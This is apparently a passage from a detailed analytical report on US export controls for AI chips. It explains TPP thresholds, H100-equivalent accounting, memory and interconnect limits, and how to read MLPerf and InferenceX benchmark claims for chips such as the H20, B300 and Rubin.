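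The H20 shows how closely a manufacturer can design to these thresholds. It uses the same large die as the H100, with much of its arithmetic capacity disabled. The disabled parts still count towards the die area, so the density is its TPP of 2,368 divided by 814 square millimetres, or about 2.9. That puts the H20 in neither category. With 32 more points of TPP it would reach 2,400 and fall into 3A090.b. It would also fall into 3A090.b if it had the same TPP but a die smaller than 740 square millimetres. An analyst who used the H20's sparse rate would get a TPP of 4,736 and a density of 5.8, and wrongly put the chip in 3A090.b.

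Because there are three TPP thresholds, writers can accurately describe the same chip in very different ways. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold, 6.6 times the 2,400 threshold and 9.9 times the 1,600 threshold. Introl puts the H200, which has the same TPP, at more than three times the threshold, using the one at 4,800. IFP writes that both chips exceed the thresholds by "almost 10x", which fits only the one at 1,600.

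The right multiple depends on what the H100 would otherwise compete with:

- 3.3 compares it with the best uncontrolled chip that isn't designed or marketed for data centres, such as a graphics card for games. BIS exempts those chips up to 4,800, whatever their density.
- 6.6 compares it with the best uncontrolled data-centre chip on a die of the same size. A die of 814 square millimetres reaches the 2,400 line before it reaches a density of 3.2, and that is where Nvidia placed the H20.
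- 9.9 compares it with the best uncontrolled data-centre chip on a small die. On any die of 500 square millimetres or less, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 already has a density of at least 3.2.

A data-centre chip would need about 3,000 square millimetres of modern silicon, nearly four times the area of the H100's die, to approach 4,800 without falling into either category. For data-centre chips, "3.3 times the threshold" therefore understates how far the H100 exceeds what a company may sell freely. Anyone who quotes a multiple should state which threshold it refers to in the same sentence.

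### Adding chips up in H100-equivalents

To compare countries or companies, analysts need to add up stocks of different chips. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses each chip as a number of H100s. Most analysts convert by peak arithmetic rate. By the figures above, an H20 is 0.15 of an H100, an MI325X is 1.32 and a B200 is 2.27. The B300 equals 2.27 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic but 3.41 by TPP, so 100,000 B300s add either 227,000 or 341,000 H100-equivalents.

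This choice can greatly affect headline results. IFP estimated the US advantage over China in computing power from chips made in 2026, assuming no exports or smuggling. The advantage was 21 times when IFP counted Blackwell chips at their 8-bit rate and 49 times at their 4-bit rate. An earlier IFP report, which used TPP, put it at 31 times for roughly the same chips.

ChinaTalk estimates that China has between 2.5 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but warns against relying on the total alone. Its example compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. One has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest generations in a few well-connected data centres. The other has about 7 million chips, nearly all of them older or weaker. ChinaTalk argues that only the first could train the next generation of leading models, because the second country's chips lack 4-bit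 arithmetic and have slower memory and connections. This is plausible for the largest training runs, which need many chips to work in step, but less so for jobs that run on a few chips at a time, where a large stock of slower chips can do a lot of useful work.

The example also shows why an estimate in H100-equivalents should come with its conversion rates. About 6.5 million of the second country's chips are types "like the H20" or repurposed general hardware. At 0.15 H100-equivalents each, 6.5 million H20s would equal only about 970,000 H100s. The remaining 500,000 chips, most of them mid-range, could not make up the difference between that figure and ChinaTalk's total at the rates given here, so ChinaTalk must have used other rates or rounded generously.

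Proposals for international agreements use the unit too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that favours halting the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would require countries to keep clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents in monitored facilities. This limit is so low that the conversion method determines whether a single machine is covered. Exceeding 16 H100s takes five B300s when measured by TPP, but eight when measured by 8-bit performance. A treaty would also have to specify how to convert future chips, which may use number formats the H100 doesn't support.

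### The limit of 12 million aggregate TPP

The American rule of November 2026 adds up TPP directly instead of using the H100-equivalent. BIS issued it under the title "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November. The rule deals with Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips but could rent them in data centres abroad. The licence requirement applies if a supplier knows that a foreign data centre exceeds or will exceed the limit. The total includes computing power provided to any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

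BIS doesn't translate the limit into numbers of chips, but dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so the 758th H100 or H200 puts a data centre over the limit. National Law Review gives the same result, and The Vanguard USA rounds it to 750. The last column below shows how much 8-bit arithmetic a data centre could provide while staying just within the limit.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | 8-bit petaFLOP/s just within the limit |
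|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1,498 |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 1,498 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 1,499 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 999 |

A Chinese company that rents B300s and works in 8-bit formats therefore gets a third less arithmetic under the limit than it would by renting any of the other chips. The limit gives such customers a reason to prefer older hardware, but the B300 becomes the better choice if they learn to use 4-bit arithmetic well.

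The limit is much lower than the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the November rule formally rescinded. The Diffusion Rule had an exception for small shipments. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) allowed exports of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. But that limit applied to chips shipped within a year, so a recipient could build up a larger stock over time, while the new limit applies to the computing power that a data centre makes available to the listed companies, whenever the chips arrived. A data centre with 5,000 H100s stays under the new limit if those companies have access to only 700 of them.

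Linked data centres count together, and Holland & Knight explains that a digital link is enough if it lets the sites operate as a single pool. TPP is a rate, so the total doesn't reflect how long a customer uses the chips. On its face, the limit treats access to 800 H100s for a day the same as access for a year, although a year's access would allow 365 times as much work.

A data centre below 12 million may still need a licence. BIS maintains that an older rule, from 2023, requires one when a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's total computing power. On that reading, the rule would cover a site with 400 H100s all rented to one Chinese company, although its aggregate TPP is 6.3 million. BIS's reading is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously advised that providing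 computing capacity as a service was not subject to its regulations.

Many exporters now have to calculate TPP routinely. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for recipients with American headquarters or parent companies. According to National Law Review (2026), exporters who use the exception must file monthly reports that include each product's TPP and the quantity shipped.

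Suppliers need the rate for the exact version of the chip they sell. National Law Review calculates that it takes four of Nvidia's GB300 racks, each with 72 chips, to exceed a total TPP of 12 million. It uses the B300's TPP of 54,000, which gives about 11.7 million for three racks. But Nvidia runs the chips faster in these racks, and IFP lists the GB300 at 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 60,000 per chip. Three racks would then total almost 13 million, and a supplier relying on the lower figure would need a licence without knowing it.

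## Comparing memory and connections between chips

The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 writes text faster because it reads its memory faster. To estimate how much memory matters for a given task, engineers use the roofline model, which treats a chip as limited either by its arithmetic or by its memory:

attainable speed = the lower of (a) the peak arithmetic rate and (b) memory bandwidth × operations per byte

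Operations per byte is the number of calculations a task requires for each byte the chip reads from memory. When this number is low, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data, and only more memory bandwidth makes it faster. Attainable speed rises with operations per byte until it reaches the chip's peak arithmetic speed. Beyond that point, only faster arithmetic helps.

An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, so it reaches its peak computing speed only on tasks with at least 590 operations per byte. The H20 does 296 trillion operations and reads 4.0 trillion bytes per second, so it needs only 74. The H20 is up to 19 per cent faster on tasks with fewer than about 88 operations per byte, and the H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast as the H20 on tasks with more.

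### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A single request to a language model includes both kinds of task. For example, suppose a user sends a prompt of 10,000 tokens to the model from the earlier example, which has 70 billion 8-bit weights.

Reading the prompt takes about 1.4 × 10^15 operations, at two operations per weight for each token. The chip processes the tokens together, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast it can read them. At peak rates, the H100 needs about 0.7 seconds and the H20 about 4.7 seconds.

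Writing the answer takes only two operations per byte read from memory, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. Each token requires reading 70 gigabytes, so the H100 can write about 48 tokens per second (3,350 gigabytes per second ÷ 70) and the H20 about 57 (4,000 ÷ 70).

These are upper limits. They assume that the chip reaches its data-sheet rates, that the whole model fits in its memory, and that every token uses every weight. The last assumption is false for models that activate only some of their weights for each token. The limits also leave out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. If both chips reached 40 per cent of their peak arithmetic rate, reading the prompt would take 1.8 seconds on the H100 and 11.8 seconds on the other chip, but the H100 would still be 6.7 times as fast.

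The H20 starts writing its output four seconds later but takes about 3.4 milliseconds less per token, so it finishes the whole request first only if the output is longer than about 1,200 tokens. Models that reason at length before they answer often write more than that, so the trend towards such models favours the H20.

IFP states that the H20 is 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference, citing a 2023 estimate by Patel and colleagues. The H20's memory bandwidth is higher by almost exactly that much, so the claim fits the stage when a model writes its response, if there are few users. It doesn't hold for reading prompts and may not hold for a service with many users.

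### Serving many users at once

Each additional user served by the same read of the weights adds two operations per byte. The table shows total tokens per second across all users, counting only the time spent on the weights.

| Users served together | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 57 |
| 10 | 479 | 571 |
| 37 | 1,771 | 2,114 |
| 45 | 2,154 | 2,114 |
| 100 | 4,786 | 2,114 |
| 300 | 14,136 | 2,114 |

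The H20 reaches its computing limit when serving 37 users at once, and the H100 overtakes it in total text output at 45. With 300 users, the H100 generates almost seven times as much text.

Memory capacity complicates this result, because the chip also has to store and reread the text of each conversation. An H100 has 10 gigabytes left after loading the model, and an H20 has 26. If each conversation takes 2 gigabytes, the H100 has room for 5 users and the H20 for 13. With that many users, both chips write about 42 tokens per second for each one, so the H20 serves 2.6 times as many users at the same speed.

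Operators can make more room for conversations by splitting the model across several chips. The H100 then still overtakes at 45 users if conversations are very short, but at about 65 if each takes half a gigabyte and about 120 if each takes one. Above roughly 1.6 gigabytes per conversation, it never overtakes, because both chips spend so much time rereading conversations. This estimate ignores the extra arithmetic on stored text, which would help the H100 somewhat. Which chip is better for inference therefore depends on how many users the operator serves together and how long their conversations are.

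### When a chip is better for every purpose

Interconnect bandwidth sets a third limit when several chips work together. A task then takes roughly the longest of three times: operations divided by the arithmetic rate, bytes read divided by memory bandwidth, and bytes exchanged between chips divided by interconnect bandwidth. The task also has to fit in memory.

If a new chip at least equals the reference chip in arithmetic, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth, none of the three times can be longer, so the new chip is at least as good for every task. If it is worse on any measure, the reference chip performs better on some task limited by that measure. This test assumes that the software for both chips is equally good, and the arithmetic comparison has to hold for every number format the buyer might use.

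The H200 passes this test against the H100 because it has better memory and the same arithmetic rate and links. Neither the H100 nor the H20 passes against the other, because the H20 has a lower arithmetic rate and the H100 has worse memory. Neither of these two is better for every purpose, so a rule that ranks them must either weight different workloads or set separate limits.

Weighting gives a definite answer, but the answer depends heavily on the weights. The H20 takes 6.7 times as long as the H100 on work limited by arithmetic, and 16 per cent less time on work limited by memory. If a workload consists only of these two kinds of work, the H20 finishes it sooner only if the H100 would spend less than 2.8 per cent of its time on the arithmetic-limited part. A rule-maker who assumed 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent would therefore reverse the ranking.

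A weighted comparison of two chips should add up the time each kind of work takes rather than average the specifications, because a chip can't use spare memory bandwidth to speed up a calculation limited by arithmetic. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic performance and 119 per cent of its memory bandwidth, so an average with equal weights makes it 67 per cent as good. But if an H100 divides its time equally between work limited by arithmetic and work limited by memory bandwidth, an H20 needs 3.8 times as long to do the same work, which makes it only 27 per cent as good.

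The choice of measure also changes the apparent size of a sale. In April 2025, IFP described Chinese orders for about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. Those chips are equivalent to about 200,000 H100s in arithmetic performance and about 1.6 million in memory bandwidth.

### The separate limits of April 2025

American officials chose separate limits after Nvidia twice designed chips around the existing rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia slowed the links between chips to make the A800 and H800, and after BIS controlled those chips too, Nvidia cut the number of processing cores to make the H20.

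On 9 April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export to China the H20 and any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government cited the risk that the chips would be used in a supercomputer in China or diverted to one. US rules already restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers, defined by total computing power within a given volume. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would meet this definition, so buyers would have needed almost 500 separate clusters to stay below it. IFP considered that unlikely because large clusters are more efficient.

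The specific numbers became public through Intel. The Sun Daily's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report, says Intel told Chinese customers that a chip would need a licence if it reached any of these levels:

- 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 gigabytes per second of input and output bandwidth, which covers links to other chips
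- 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two combined

The combined limit prevents a manufacturer from building a chip that comes close to the maximum on both. A chip with 1,300 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth must have less than 400 for its connections. A chip with connections as fast as the H20's 900 must have less than 800 for memory, a fifth of what the H20 has. Even with a memory bandwidth of 1,400, a chip would write at most 20 tokens per second in the example above, compared with the H20's 57.

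The H20's memory bandwidth, at 4,000 gigabytes per second, is far above the limit, but its connections are slightly below their limit of 1,100. Its links to other chips provide 900 gigabytes per second, and its connection to the rest of the server adds about 130. The Sun Daily's report that the H20 far exceeds these limits is therefore true only of its memory bandwidth. The H20 needed a licence because of its memory.

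Nvidia's description of the rule also differs from Intel's. A chip with 2,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth would fall short of the H20's bandwidth but exceed the 1,400 in Intel's description. The government may have meant the same limits in both cases, but it set them in notices to individual companies, so outsiders had to reconstruct them from what the companies disclosed.

Nvidia first estimated that the requirement would cost it $5.5 billion, and its shares fell almost 7 per cent after the market closed (Lim, 2025). The actual charge was $4.5 billion (NVIDIA, 2025). The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

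The limits left it to officials to decide whether China could buy the H20. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* says the administration reversed its policy after three months. The Commerce Department began issuing licences in August, DW reported, and the Congressional Research Service says the government was to receive 15 per cent of the proceeds. In November 2026, officials still allowed sales of the H20 and H200 to vetted Chinese companies, but Nvidia had stopped shipping them, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

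IFP had proposed two ways to write such a control into regulation. BIS could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory of a kind it already controls, or it could add memory bandwidth to the measures it already uses, TPP and performance density. IFP thought the first option simpler and the second more flexible. The second is also harder to design around. The Congressional Research Service reports that after the H20 restriction, Nvidia planned a chip called the B30 with GDDR7, a type of memory used in graphics cards. A bandwidth limit would cover that chip if its memory were fast enough, but a rule about high-bandwidth memory would not.

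In its January 2026 rule, BIS counts all bandwidth between the processor and its main memory, whatever the type and wherever the memory is. Any of this bandwidth that doesn't count as interconnect bandwidth must count as memory bandwidth, so a manufacturer can't exclude it by relabelling it. A chip that keeps all its data on the processor has no such bandwidth to count. The laboratory that tests each shipment must also confirm the chip's interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity, although the rule sets no limit on either.

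Congress may write the April 2025 numbers into law. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) uses all three, alongside the existing limits on TPP and performance density. A data-centre chip that reached any one of these limits would need a licence for export to China, even if its arithmetic were slow. The Act is one of the bills due to go into the annual defence bill, and Eastland reports that it changed little in the negotiations.

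But the bill's stricter category, for "restricted" chips, uses only TPP and performance density. For chips first sold after 1 January 2026, its thresholds on these two measures are the same as those for the ordinary licence requirement. A new chip with the H20's arithmetic performance and die size would fall just outside this category, however fast its memory, just as the H20 fell outside the 2023 rule. The bill would still require a licence for a new chip like the H20.

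### Can many weak chips replace a few strong ones?

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in April 2026 that limits on individual chips achieve little. ChinaTalk quotes him calling AI "a parallel computing problem" and asking why China, which has plenty of energy, couldn't simply use four or ten times as many chips. ChinaTalk replies that chips have to wait for one another whenever they exchange data, so each additional chip helps less, until adding more doesn't help at all.

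Whether he is right depends on how often the chips have to exchange data. If each chip or small group holds its own copy of a model and serves its own users, the groups hardly need to communicate, and ten times as many groups can serve ten times as many people. Connections matter more than the individual chip when many chips work on the same calculation, as in training or when a user wants a fast response from a very large model.

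For example, suppose an operator runs the 10,000-token prompt through an 80-layer model, with every layer split across several H20s. The chips have to add up their partial results twice per layer, and each partial result contains 8,192 numbers of 16 bits for every token. In the usual method, each chip sends and receives nearly twice that much data. The table assumes peak speeds and no calculation during the exchanges.

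| Hardware | Link bandwidth per chip (GB/s, both directions) | Arithmetic (seconds) | Exchange (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | not needed | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 8 H20s | 900 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 8 H20s | 100 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 80 H20s | 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Eight H20s with their normal links are as fast as one H100, which supports Huang's claim. With links a ninth as fast, they take twice as long, and even 80 of them are slower than one H100. Adding chips reduces the arithmetic each one does, but not the data each one exchanges. Engineers can reduce the problem by having the chips calculate and communicate at the same time, or by giving each chip different layers of the model, which requires much less exchange but can leave chips idle while they wait for their turn.

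ChinaTalk's argument is therefore strongest for chips with slow links or for large numbers of chips spread over many servers. It notes that even among eight B200s in one server, the links carry 14.4 terabytes per second in total while the memory delivers 64, and that connections between servers are usually slower. The argument is weaker for the H20, whose links are as fast as the H100's but have to supply data for only a seventh as much arithmetic. ChinaTalk counts H20-type chips among the weak ones in its example without making this distinction.

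ChinaTalk also warns that slow communication can make training unstable or stop it from working. That can happen if chips continue with outdated results. Usually, each chip waits for the results from all the others, so slow links mainly make training longer and more expensive. ChinaTalk supports its case with reasoning and hardware specifications, not with measurements of training runs on large clusters of weak chips.

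There is some evidence that weaker chips can train substantial models. IFP points to signs that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, used H20s for its Hunyuan-Large model, which reportedly took 3.5 × 10^24 operations. IFP estimates that 2,700 H20s would have needed four to nine months, and infers that Tencent probably had a larger cluster. But the published instructions that mention H20s cover only fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a trained model, and the whole run took less than a twentieth of 10^26 operations. This is therefore weak evidence about whether H20s could train the largest models.

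An analyst can still use Huang's argument by checking how many of the weaker chips would match the stronger one in arithmetic, whether the buyer can get that many, and whether the links between them are fast enough for the intended task. If the buyer needs eight and can get them, and the links are fast enough, a limit on the single chip mainly makes computing more expensive. If the weaker chips also have slow links, the limit can rule out some tasks.

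### The case for a single measure

Each additional measure makes a rule harder to apply and gives companies and officials more to dispute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a system for halting dangerous training runs that would use only a count of arithmetic operations as its trigger. The paper accepts that memory and interconnect affect how much of a cluster's arithmetic capacity it can use, but considers them too complex and variable for a clear trigger and would keep them for secondary checks. ChinaTalk criticizes simple totals but still calls arithmetic performance perhaps the best single measure for now.

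With a single measure, a manufacturer can tell early in the design whether it will need a licence, a customs officer can check one number, and nobody has to agree on a typical workload. A single measure also avoids restricting products that are strong in only one respect. Nvidia raised a similar concern about the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal to give American buyers priority. The bill used thresholds such as memory bandwidth and covered the H20. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* quotes the company's warning that the bill would affect every industry that uses mainstream computing chips.

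The argument is most convincing for large training runs, where arithmetic is usually the limiting factor. It is weaker for inference, where a manufacturer can offer a lot without exceeding an arithmetic limit, as the H20 shows. Complexity is a better objection to weighting workloads than to setting separate limits. The number of operations per byte varies by task, but a chip's memory bandwidth is a fixed figure on its data sheet and no harder to check than its arithmetic rate. A published rule with three or four such figures would still be predictable, and more so than the limits of April 2025, which customers learned about from Intel.

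A single measure also works well when everything else in the comparison stays constant. For example, in its January 2026 rule, BIS measures the volume cap in TPP. Because the cap compares shipments of the same product, using memory or any other specification instead would give the same percentage.

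## Reading benchmark results and testing chips

The limits described so far use figures from data sheets, which state a chip's maximum performance. A benchmark measures how fast a chip completes a set task with particular software, and it can rank chips differently. In December 2024, SemiAnalysis published tests of AMD's MI300X, which has the same peak arithmetic rate as the MI325X and therefore a TPP 32 per cent above the H100's. The MI300X reached about 620 trillion operations per second when multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers, while the H100 reached about 720 trillion. This was 47 per cent of the MI300X's peak and 73 per cent of the H100's. SemiAnalysis blamed the MI300X's lower percentage mainly on AMD's software. By October 2025, when it launched its own benchmark, SemiAnalysis was encountering faults in that software far less often.

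### How MLPerf times a training run

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, publishes MLPerf, the best-known set of benchmarks for AI hardware. For each test in MLPerf Training, MLCommons specifies a model, a dataset and a target quality. A company trains the model on its own system, and the score is the time taken to reach the target. One test, for example, uses reinforcement learning to improve a model's coding until the model reaches an accuracy of 0.69. Google reports that 640 of its TPUs took 18.02 minutes on this test.

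MLPerf has two divisions. In the closed division, everyone trains the specified model in essentially the same way, so differences in results come from the hardware and the software that runs it. In the open division, companies may change the model or the training method, so those results are much less useful for ranking chips.

The tests are far shorter than real training runs. MLCommons (2026) describes its test with the GPT-OSS 20B model as a "representative sliver" of the full process. The largest clusters finish the test with DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, in under two minutes. The scores therefore barely reflect failures during training, which matter a great deal in a run that lasts weeks.

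Nvidia's Rubin chip had its first training results in the latest round, v6.1, in November 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its chips had the fastest time in all seven tests, with Rubin used in six, and no other maker had results in every test. Server makers and cloud companies submit results too. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, counts 20 organisations that used Nvidia hardware.

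The table shows DeepSeek-V3 results that Nvidia and Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* report. The last column multiplies the number of chips by the time.

| Chip | Number of chips | Time (minutes) | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 256 | 16.12 | 4,127 |
| Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,239 |
| GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,223 |
| GB300 | 8,192 | 1.53 | 12,534 |
| GB300 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,131 |
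| Google TPU7x | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,926 |

When each runs on 1,024 chips, Rubin does almost twice as much work per chip as the GB300. Comparing each chip's largest entry would make Rubin look 3.3 times as good. This is because the GB300's largest entry uses a cluster ten times the size, where it needs 72 per cent more chip time than it does with 1,024 chips. Google's TPU takes 11 per cent longer than the same number of GB300s.

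AMD is missing from this table. Its largest entry used 128 chips, and it submitted nothing for DeepSeek-V3 or the reinforcement learning test. Hardwareluxx found that only one test allowed a clean comparison of three different chips. That test fine-tunes an older Llama model on eight chips, and Hardwareluxx warns that even there the ranking also reflects server design, networking and software. A missing result may mean that a chip is slow, that its software isn't ready or that its maker had other priorities, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

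### How MLPerf tests a finished model

In MLPerf Inference, a company runs a specified model and must keep its accuracy close to a reference level. The score is usually the number of tokens or queries processed per second. In the offline scenario, all the queries are available at the start and there is no limit on delay. In the server scenario, queries arrive irregularly and the system has to answer quickly. Some models also have an interactive scenario with stricter limits on delay.

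These limits greatly affect the score. In the September 2025 round, the server scenario for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, required a first token within 2 seconds and then at least 12.5 tokens per second for each user. NVIDIA lists its record as 5,842 tokens per second per chip in the offline scenario and 2,907 in the server scenario.

MLPerf results also leave out important chips. According to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, Google didn't submit its newest TPU to the April 2026 round, and AMD gave no result for DeepSeek-R1. The accelerators in that round came from AMD, Nvidia and Intel, so officials can't use it to compare American chips with Chinese ones.

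Rubin first appeared in MLPerf Inference in the September 2026 round, v6.1. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports up to 3.7 times the GB300's throughput. According to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026), on the Russian-language site electrikman.ru, that figure is for a model that interprets images, and the gain on DeepSeek-R1 was up to 2.5 times. The same article says both were preview results, for hardware not yet widely available.

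MLCommons published another benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, in November 2026. It tests systems on the work of AI agents, which take many steps and keep a growing history. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Rubin, running Kimi K3, a large open model, produced more than 10 times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300 while giving each user at least 50 tokens per second.

The Rubin system produced 41,414 tokens per second on 32 chips and the GB300 system 2,210 on 48, which makes Rubin 28 times as fast per chip. The two systems ran under different conditions, although Koparkar describes their response speed as the same. The GB300 system gave each user 56 tokens per second instead of 50, delivered the first token in half the time, and handled only 48 requests at once, compared with Rubin's 1,024. With more requests at once, the GB300 system might have produced more text and still met the limit. MLCommons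 had verified the GB300 result but not yet the Rubin result.

Accounting for power also changes the comparison. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* gives 2,300 watts for Rubin and 1,400 for the GB300. The last column below divides the gain per chip by the ratio of these two figures, except for Endpoints, where it uses the reported power of the whole system.

| Test | Rubin relative to GB300, per chip | Rubin relative to GB300, per watt |
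|---|---|---|
| Training: reinforcement learning, recommendations | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| Training: four smaller language and image tests | 1.5 to 1.6 | 0.91 to 0.97 |
| Training: DeepSeek-V3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Inference: DeepSeek-R1 | up to 2.5 | up to 1.5 |
| Inference: images and text | up to 3.7 | up to 2.3 |
| Endpoints: Kimi K3 | 28 | 11 |

Rubin is faster per chip than the GB300 in all seven training tests. But if both chips draw their rated power, the GB300 does 3 to 17 per cent more work per watt in six of them. A data centre with a fixed power supply might therefore be better off with the GB300, the older chip, for the kinds of training in those six tests.

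### A benchmark that follows the software

MLPerf results date from a particular round, while SemiAnalysis reruns its own inference benchmark as software changes. That benchmark, InferenceX (called InferenceMAX until February 2026), plots how many tokens per second each chip produces at different speeds per user.

*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) illustrates why a whole curve is necessary. The GB200 and the B200 are versions of the same Blackwell chip, and the GB200's peak rate is only 11 per cent higher by IFP's figures. But Nvidia connects GB200s in groups of 72 and B200s in groups of 8. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GB200 produces almost three times as many tokens as a B200. At 130, it has almost no advantage and costs more per token, because an operator offering that speed can serve only a few users at once, and their work fits on eight chips.

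Whether AMD's MI355X or Nvidia's B200 performs better depends on the number format and the software. In 8-bit formats, with the same open-source software on both, the two perform about equally, with the MI355X slightly ahead at moderate speeds. With Nvidia's own software, the B200 leads. In 4-bit formats, the B200 leads by a wide margin if the operator uses separate groups of chips to process prompts and generate answers, as large AI companies do. Patel and colleagues found that AMD's optimisations worked well individually but poorly together.

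A chip's advantage also depends on the model it runs. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts*, which used SemiAnalysis data from December 2025, found that the B200 outperformed the MI355X on models that use all their weights for every token and on small mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. With DeepSeek-R1, a large mixture-of-experts model, communication between servers slowed every system built from groups of eight chips. On that model, the GB200 was up to 28 times as fast as the MI355X. Although the GB200 cost nearly twice as much per chip, its cost per token was as low as one-fifteenth that of the alternatives.

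In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added a test called AgentX to its InferenceX benchmark. Earlier tests mostly used single questions of a fixed length. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) argues that this is unrealistic, because coding agents now account for most traffic and reuse most of the text they have already processed. The new test replays long coding sessions with up to a million tokens of context. It covers Nvidia and AMD chips, with Google's TPUs due later in 2026, but the paper lists no Chinese chips. Nvidia and AMD lend hardware for InferenceX and help to tune it, so the benchmark is less independent of chip makers than a government laboratory would be, although anyone can inspect its code and data.

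### Claims by chip makers

Chipmakers cite these benchmarks selectively. In March 2026, Nvidia used InferenceX data to claim that the GB300 produces 50 times as many tokens per watt as its Hopper chips, at a thirty-fifth of the cost per token. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) objects that the GB300 ran in a 4-bit format with a technique that predicts several tokens at once, while the Hopper chips ran in an 8-bit format. AMD says its MI355X often matches or beats the GB300 when both run in the same modes.

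Other measures of the GB300's lead over Hopper vary even more. Its TPP is 3.8 times the H100's. In the September 2025 MLPerf round, NVIDIA put the GB300's offline throughput on DeepSeek-R1 at about five times that of Hopper systems. Patel and colleagues found a lead of up to 100 times, or 65 times if both chips used 8-bit formats. These figures are compatible. As the required speed per user rises, an older system eventually produces hardly any text, so a maker can get a very large ratio by choosing a speed near the old chip's limit.

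Nvidia's claims for Rubin also cover a wide range. The company first claimed three times the GB300's performance per watt and later, according to Hardwareluxx, 67 times its throughput in agentic work. After the April 2026 MLPerf round, Nvidia, AMD and Intel all claimed top places. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* notes that the three companies used different systems, models and scenarios. Before using a claim that compares two chips, an analyst should find out the model, number format, speed per user, system size and date for each. A figure that begins with "up to" is the best result the company found, not a typical one.

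### How much software adds

The date matters because software alone can raise a chip's score a great deal:

| Hardware and test | Period | Gain from software |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, MLPerf Inference | September 2025 to April 2026 | up to 2.7 times |
| Nvidia systems, MLPerf Inference | April to September 2026 | up to 1.6 times |
| AMD chips, DeepSeek-R1 in a 4-bit format | December 2025 to January 2026 | up to 2 times |
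| B200, DeepSeek-R1 | October 2025 to February 2026 | 2 times at some speeds |
| H200, DeepSeek-R1 | October 2025 to February 2026 | none |

The first figure comes from the April 2026 version of Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, the second from the September version, and the others from Patel and colleagues. In the November 2026 results, Hardwareluxx also found training gains on unchanged hardware of about 20 per cent for AMD and 20 to 85 per cent for Nvidia.

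The H200's score didn't improve, because Nvidia's software was already close to the most the chip could do on that task. A new chip is therefore likely to gain on an established one over time. If a new chip matched the H200 at launch and then improved as much as the GB300 did, it would be 2.7 times as fast as the H200 seven months later. An official who had classified it by its first score would have badly underestimated it.

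Software raises scores largely by increasing utilisation. Meta's utilisation for Llama 3.1 in 2024 was 38 to 43 per cent, which is still close to the usual range for well-optimised training of about 35 to 45 per cent in public benchmarks. CoreWeave, a cloud company, now reports more than 50 per cent on Hopper chips. Poorly optimised training may reach only 10 to 20 per cent.

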